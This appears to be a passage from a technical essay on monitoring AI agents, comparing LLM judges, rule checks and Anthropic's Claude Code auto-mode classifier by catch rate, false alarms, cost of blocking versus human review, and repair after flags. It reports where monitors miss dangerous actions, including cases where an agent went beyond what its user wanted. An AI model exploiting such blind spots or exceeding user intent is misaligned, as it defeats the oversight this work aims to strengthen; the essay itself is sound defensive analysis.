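Dubey tested what happens when measured rates replace assumed ones in an escalation system, where a lightweight statistical monitor follows every step of a run and calls an LLM judge only when the run looks suspicious. Dubey first assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy cases. Under that assumption, the system found 82% of the failures it would have found by calling the judge at every step, with 8% of the calls.

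Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 55% of failures (95% interval, 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases (2% to 13%). When Dubey used these rates in the same analysis, the share of failures found fell from 82% to 43%, and it stayed between 39% and 47% in five repetitions. The system still made only 6% of the calls, so the cost saving remained, and a team that tracked only its spending would not have noticed the drop.

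The runs in this analysis were simulated, so 43% isn't an estimate for any deployed agent. The judge's catch rate also differed greatly between types of failure. It caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases in the same set of runs. If the judge had to confirm each of the monitor's alarms, it would therefore dismiss most of the correct alarms about corrupted data. A system that acted on an alarm from either detector would keep those correct alarms, but it would also act on more false ones.

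### Precision when errors are rare

Precision depends on the error rate as well as on the detector:

precision = *e* × *c* / (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct if 1% of runs were wrong, and 63% if 5% were. These figures fit the rates for Gemma 3 27B, an open model that caught 85% of the seeded faults and flagged about 3% of the correct runs. Among 10,000 runs with 100 errors, it would flag 85 wrong runs and about 256 correct ones. With 500 errors, it would flag 425 wrong runs and about 246 correct ones. The share of correct flags is lower in the first case because there are far fewer errors to catch but about as many false alarms.

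The same calculation for two other judges in the study shows that the judge with the highest catch rate isn't always the most useful. Their precision figures are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 5% errors | Precision at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | about 27% | about 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 63% | 25% |
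| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | about 80% | about 40% |

A hospital that wanted to review as many dangerous orders as possible might choose gpt-oss 120B and accept the false alarms. One that wanted to stop orders automatically would have more reason to choose gpt-oss 20B, although that model's false-alarm rate is based on only one or two flags among 193 correct runs.

### When to block and when to ask a person

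Whether a precision of 25% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose that an undetected wrong refund costs the company €15, that stopping a correct refund costs €5 because the customer has to call again, and that five minutes of a reviewer's time cost €2.50. Suppose also that reviewers are always right and that a wrong refund costs nothing more once the system has stopped it. The average cost of each flagged run is then:

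| Precision | Let the run pass | Block it | Send it to a reviewer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | €11.40 | €1.20 | €2.50 | Block |
| 38% | €5.70 | €3.10 | €2.50 | Review |
| 10% | €1.50 | €4.50 | €2.50 | Let pass |

With these costs, blocking is cheapest when precision is above 50%, review is cheapest between 17% and 50%, and ignoring the flags is cheapest below 17%. The refund rule has a precision of 76% when 5% of runs are wrong and 38% when 1% are. If the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the team should stop blocking flagged refunds and have someone review them, even though the rule still catches the same share of wrong runs and flags the same share of correct ones.

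The severity of an undetected error mainly changes the lower limit. If the error cost €1,000, reviewing a flag would be worthwhile at any precision above 0.25%. The upper limit depends on the harm from stopping a correct run. Mistakenly delaying an urgent drug order could injure a patient, so a hospital might want a person to decide even if 90% of the flags were right.

A team that sets its thresholds by severity also needs to know the catch rate for severe errors. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, caught 78% of all the faults in Ghafouri's study but missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine. Nine overdoses is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to choose a judge for medication orders by its overall catch rate.

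Reviewers' time sets a further limit for detectors that give each run a score. For Advani's classifier, the precision at three flag rates gives these numbers in 10,000 runs:

| Runs flagged | Errors among them | Flags added | Errors among the added flags | Precision of the added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 360 | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

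The team should review about 1,000 flags, or fewer if it doesn't have the 83 hours that would take. The next 1,000 would take another 83 hours, and their precision is only 12%, below the 17% at which review is worthwhile. The average precision over all 2,000 flags is still 31%, but only because it includes the first 1,000. The classifier would probably do worse on new tasks, which would lower the limit.

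### Reviewers miss errors too

Human reviewers don't catch every wrong run that reaches them. If they clear a fifth of the wrong runs that the refund rule flags, the guardrail stops 240 of the 500 wrong runs, and its catch rate is 48% instead of 60%.

Reviewers can do much worse than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its programming agent. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and once in each session the researchers replaced a request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the permission requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

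Anthropic was announcing the classifier as its new default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. The article gives no false-alarm rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people stop reading when nearly every request is harmless. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A reviewer who receives a few flags with good precision will probably pay more attention, although the experiment didn't test this.

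### Making a false alarm cheap

A team can also make each false alarm less disruptive, rather than reduce how many occur. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the classifier blocks a command. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

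The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking. The second examines only the commands the first flags, and reasons about them before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubles the misses. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

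Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can give low precision. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 17% of the blocked actions will be dangerous. In a session with 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%, assuming false alarms are independent. Both figures would be hard to accept if each block ended the session, but they matter much less when the agent can try again.

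The refund agent could use the same approach. If it requests a refund without an eligibility check, the guardrail can block the call and return an error that names the missing step. Once the agent has run the check, the refund can go through. A retry won't help if the rule is wrong, because a fixed rule will reject the same correct refund every time. The guardrail needs a limit on retries, after which a person decides.

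### Adding a second detector

Suppose the refund team adds a second detector that catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct runs. The benefit depends on which errors it catches. If it and the rule miss errors independently, both miss 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of errors, so together they catch 80%. If it catches only errors that the rule already catches, the pair still catches 60%. False alarms increase in both cases. If the false alarms are also independent, at least one detector flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95% of correct runs, or 565 a month.

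| The guardrail acts when | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule flags the run | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| Either flags it, independent misses | 400 | 565 | 41% |
| Either flags it, fully overlapping misses | 300 | 565 | 35% |
| Both flag it, independent misses | 150 | 5 | 97% |

If the two detectors' misses are independent, the second detector adds 100 caught errors and 470 false alarms, so its extra flags have a precision of about 18%. That is barely enough to justify reviewing them at the costs above, and far too low for automatic blocking. If the misses overlap fully, the second detector adds 470 false alarms and catches nothing new. As a compromise, the team might block a run when both detectors flag it and send it to a person when only one does. The team could also treat single flags differently depending on which detector raised them, since a flag from the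 rule alone is much more likely to be right than one from the second detector alone.

LLM judges seem to miss many of the same errors. Ghafouri's six judges caught 84% of the faults on average. If their misses had been independent, a majority vote would have caught about 94%, but it caught 87%. The rule checker's misses overlapped much less with the judges'. The checker missed 29% of the faults and the judges' majority vote missed 13%. If those misses had been independent, about 4% of the faults would have escaped both, which is close to the actual 3%. This suggests adding a detector that works differently before adding more judges.

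Repeated verdicts from one judge may add even less. Mohammadi tried flagging a run if any of three verdicts was negative, instead of requiring a majority. The catch rate for invented promises rose from 16% to 36%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%. If 5% of runs were wrong, overall precision would fall from 82% to 70%. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the verdicts, so it might do worse on new runs.

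A team can estimate how much the two detectors' misses overlap without labelling anything new. In the refund example, staff found 10 errors that the rule had missed. If the second detector catches five of them, its catch rate on the rule's misses is 50%, the same as its overall catch rate, as expected if the two detectors miss errors independently. With only 10 errors, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so the team can detect an almost complete overlap but not much more.

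### Repairing a flagged run

A detector with very few false alarms can trigger repairs as well as block runs. Dubey used the recomputation and required-call checks this way. When a check failed, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Dubey tried several versions of this repair on each failed run, three times each.

| What the agent received after going back | Failed runs recovered |
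|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check, without any values | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The failed check with the values it had found | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

The first row is the control, which is needed because some runs succeed on a second attempt by luck. Naming the failed check recovered 45% of the 55 runs, and it is the only version whose advantage over the control remains statistically significant after correcting for testing several versions. The fourth version often included the correct total and did no better, so the advantage doesn't come from giving away the answer.

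Over all 120 runs, the best version raised the agent's success rate from 52% to 73%, using about one extra model call per run. It recovered 25 failed runs and spoiled no correct ones, because the checks had flagged no correct runs. A plain retry would have recovered about nine of the 25 and raised the success rate to about 60%. The gain could be smaller elsewhere, because the agents were small open models working on generated tasks, and the numbers of correct and flagged runs match those in the set Dubey inspected when writing the checks.

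The catch rate limits what repair can achieve:

gain in success rate = error rate × catch rate × share of caught runs repaired

Here that is 0.475 × 0.96 × 0.45, or about 21 percentage points. The recomputation rule caught 60% of the failures in this set, so using it alone would have raised the success rate to about 65%. Some failures are also beyond the agent's control. If a tool returns corrupted data, a retry will usually fetch the same data, so Dubey's system passes those runs on instead of repairing them.

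Acting on a false alarm can make an agent fail at a task it would have completed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 to interrupt agents during a run, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning that the run was likely to fail. On questions that required several steps of research, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. The same intervention left an agent built on GLM-4.7 at about 70%.

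They express the effect with three rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without any intervention, *r* the share of these that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate, *p*, is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures the intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed about 89% of the time, a rate at which few companies would deploy it. The intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, which gives a threshold of 82%. As predicted, the intervention helped on the full set of 202 tasks, but the clearest gain was only 2.8 points.

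A better detector might not have solved the problem. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57% without any intervention, 51% when the detector triggered interruptions, and 49% when interruptions came at random with the same frequency. On the research questions, nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. The agents thus reacted badly to the interruption itself, and a more specific message didn't reliably help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, the success rate rose from 50% to 54% for Qwen-3-8B, still below the 57% without intervention, and fell from 37% to 25% for MiniMax-M2.1. They advise running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before turning it on.

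In the same formula, *d* was zero for Dubey because the checks raised no false alarms, so any rescued run was a gain. For the refund rule, *r* would be 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% if repairs worked as well as they did for Dubey, which would add 1.35 points to the success rate. Even if every false alarm ruined a correct refund, the loss would be only 0.95 points. The second detector on its own would add at most 1.1 points and could lower the rate by as much as 4.75 points. The team should use the rule to trigger repairs, but run a pilot before letting the second detector do so.

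### Running a rule and relying on it

Measuring a catch rate isn't always worth the cost. Reading 500 unflagged runs takes 42 hours, which costs about €1,250 at the same wage, and the estimate is still uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose which examples to label that narrows the confidence interval, but people still have to label them. The refund rule finds 300 errors a month, worth €4,500 at €15 each. A team that kept the rule switched off until it had measured the catch rate would lose more than it could save by waiting.

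A team can decide whether to run a rule without knowing its catch rate. It needs to know how many errors the rule finds, how many false alarms it raises and how much each one matters, all of which it can learn by reading the flags. If the agent had made 1,500 errors instead of 500, the catch rate would fall from 60% to 20%, but the rule would still find the same 300 errors. Checks like Dubey's, which flagged none of 64 correct runs on new tasks, are worth turning on immediately. A team that is unsure about false alarms can start by recording the flags without blocking anything.

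The catch rate matters when a team relies on the rule to have found most of the errors. A team does this when it reports an error rate to management, stops reading samples, lets the agent issue larger refunds or cancels another check. Zhang and colleagues recommend running automated judges only as a cheap check for known problems, and having people read conversations to assess the agent's quality.

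Suppose the refund team pays €1,200 a month for a reconciliation service that finds every wrong refund the rule misses. If the team assumed the rule had a catch rate of 90%, it would estimate 33 misses, worth about €500, and cancel the service. The estimate from the sample of 500 unflagged runs is 192 misses, worth about €2,900. Even the low end of its interval, 92 misses, is worth €1,380, which is more than the service costs, so the rough measurement is enough to justify keeping it.

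If the service cost €20,000 a month, the team could cancel it without labelling anything, because even at a catch rate of 20%, the rule would miss 1,200 errors, worth €18,000.
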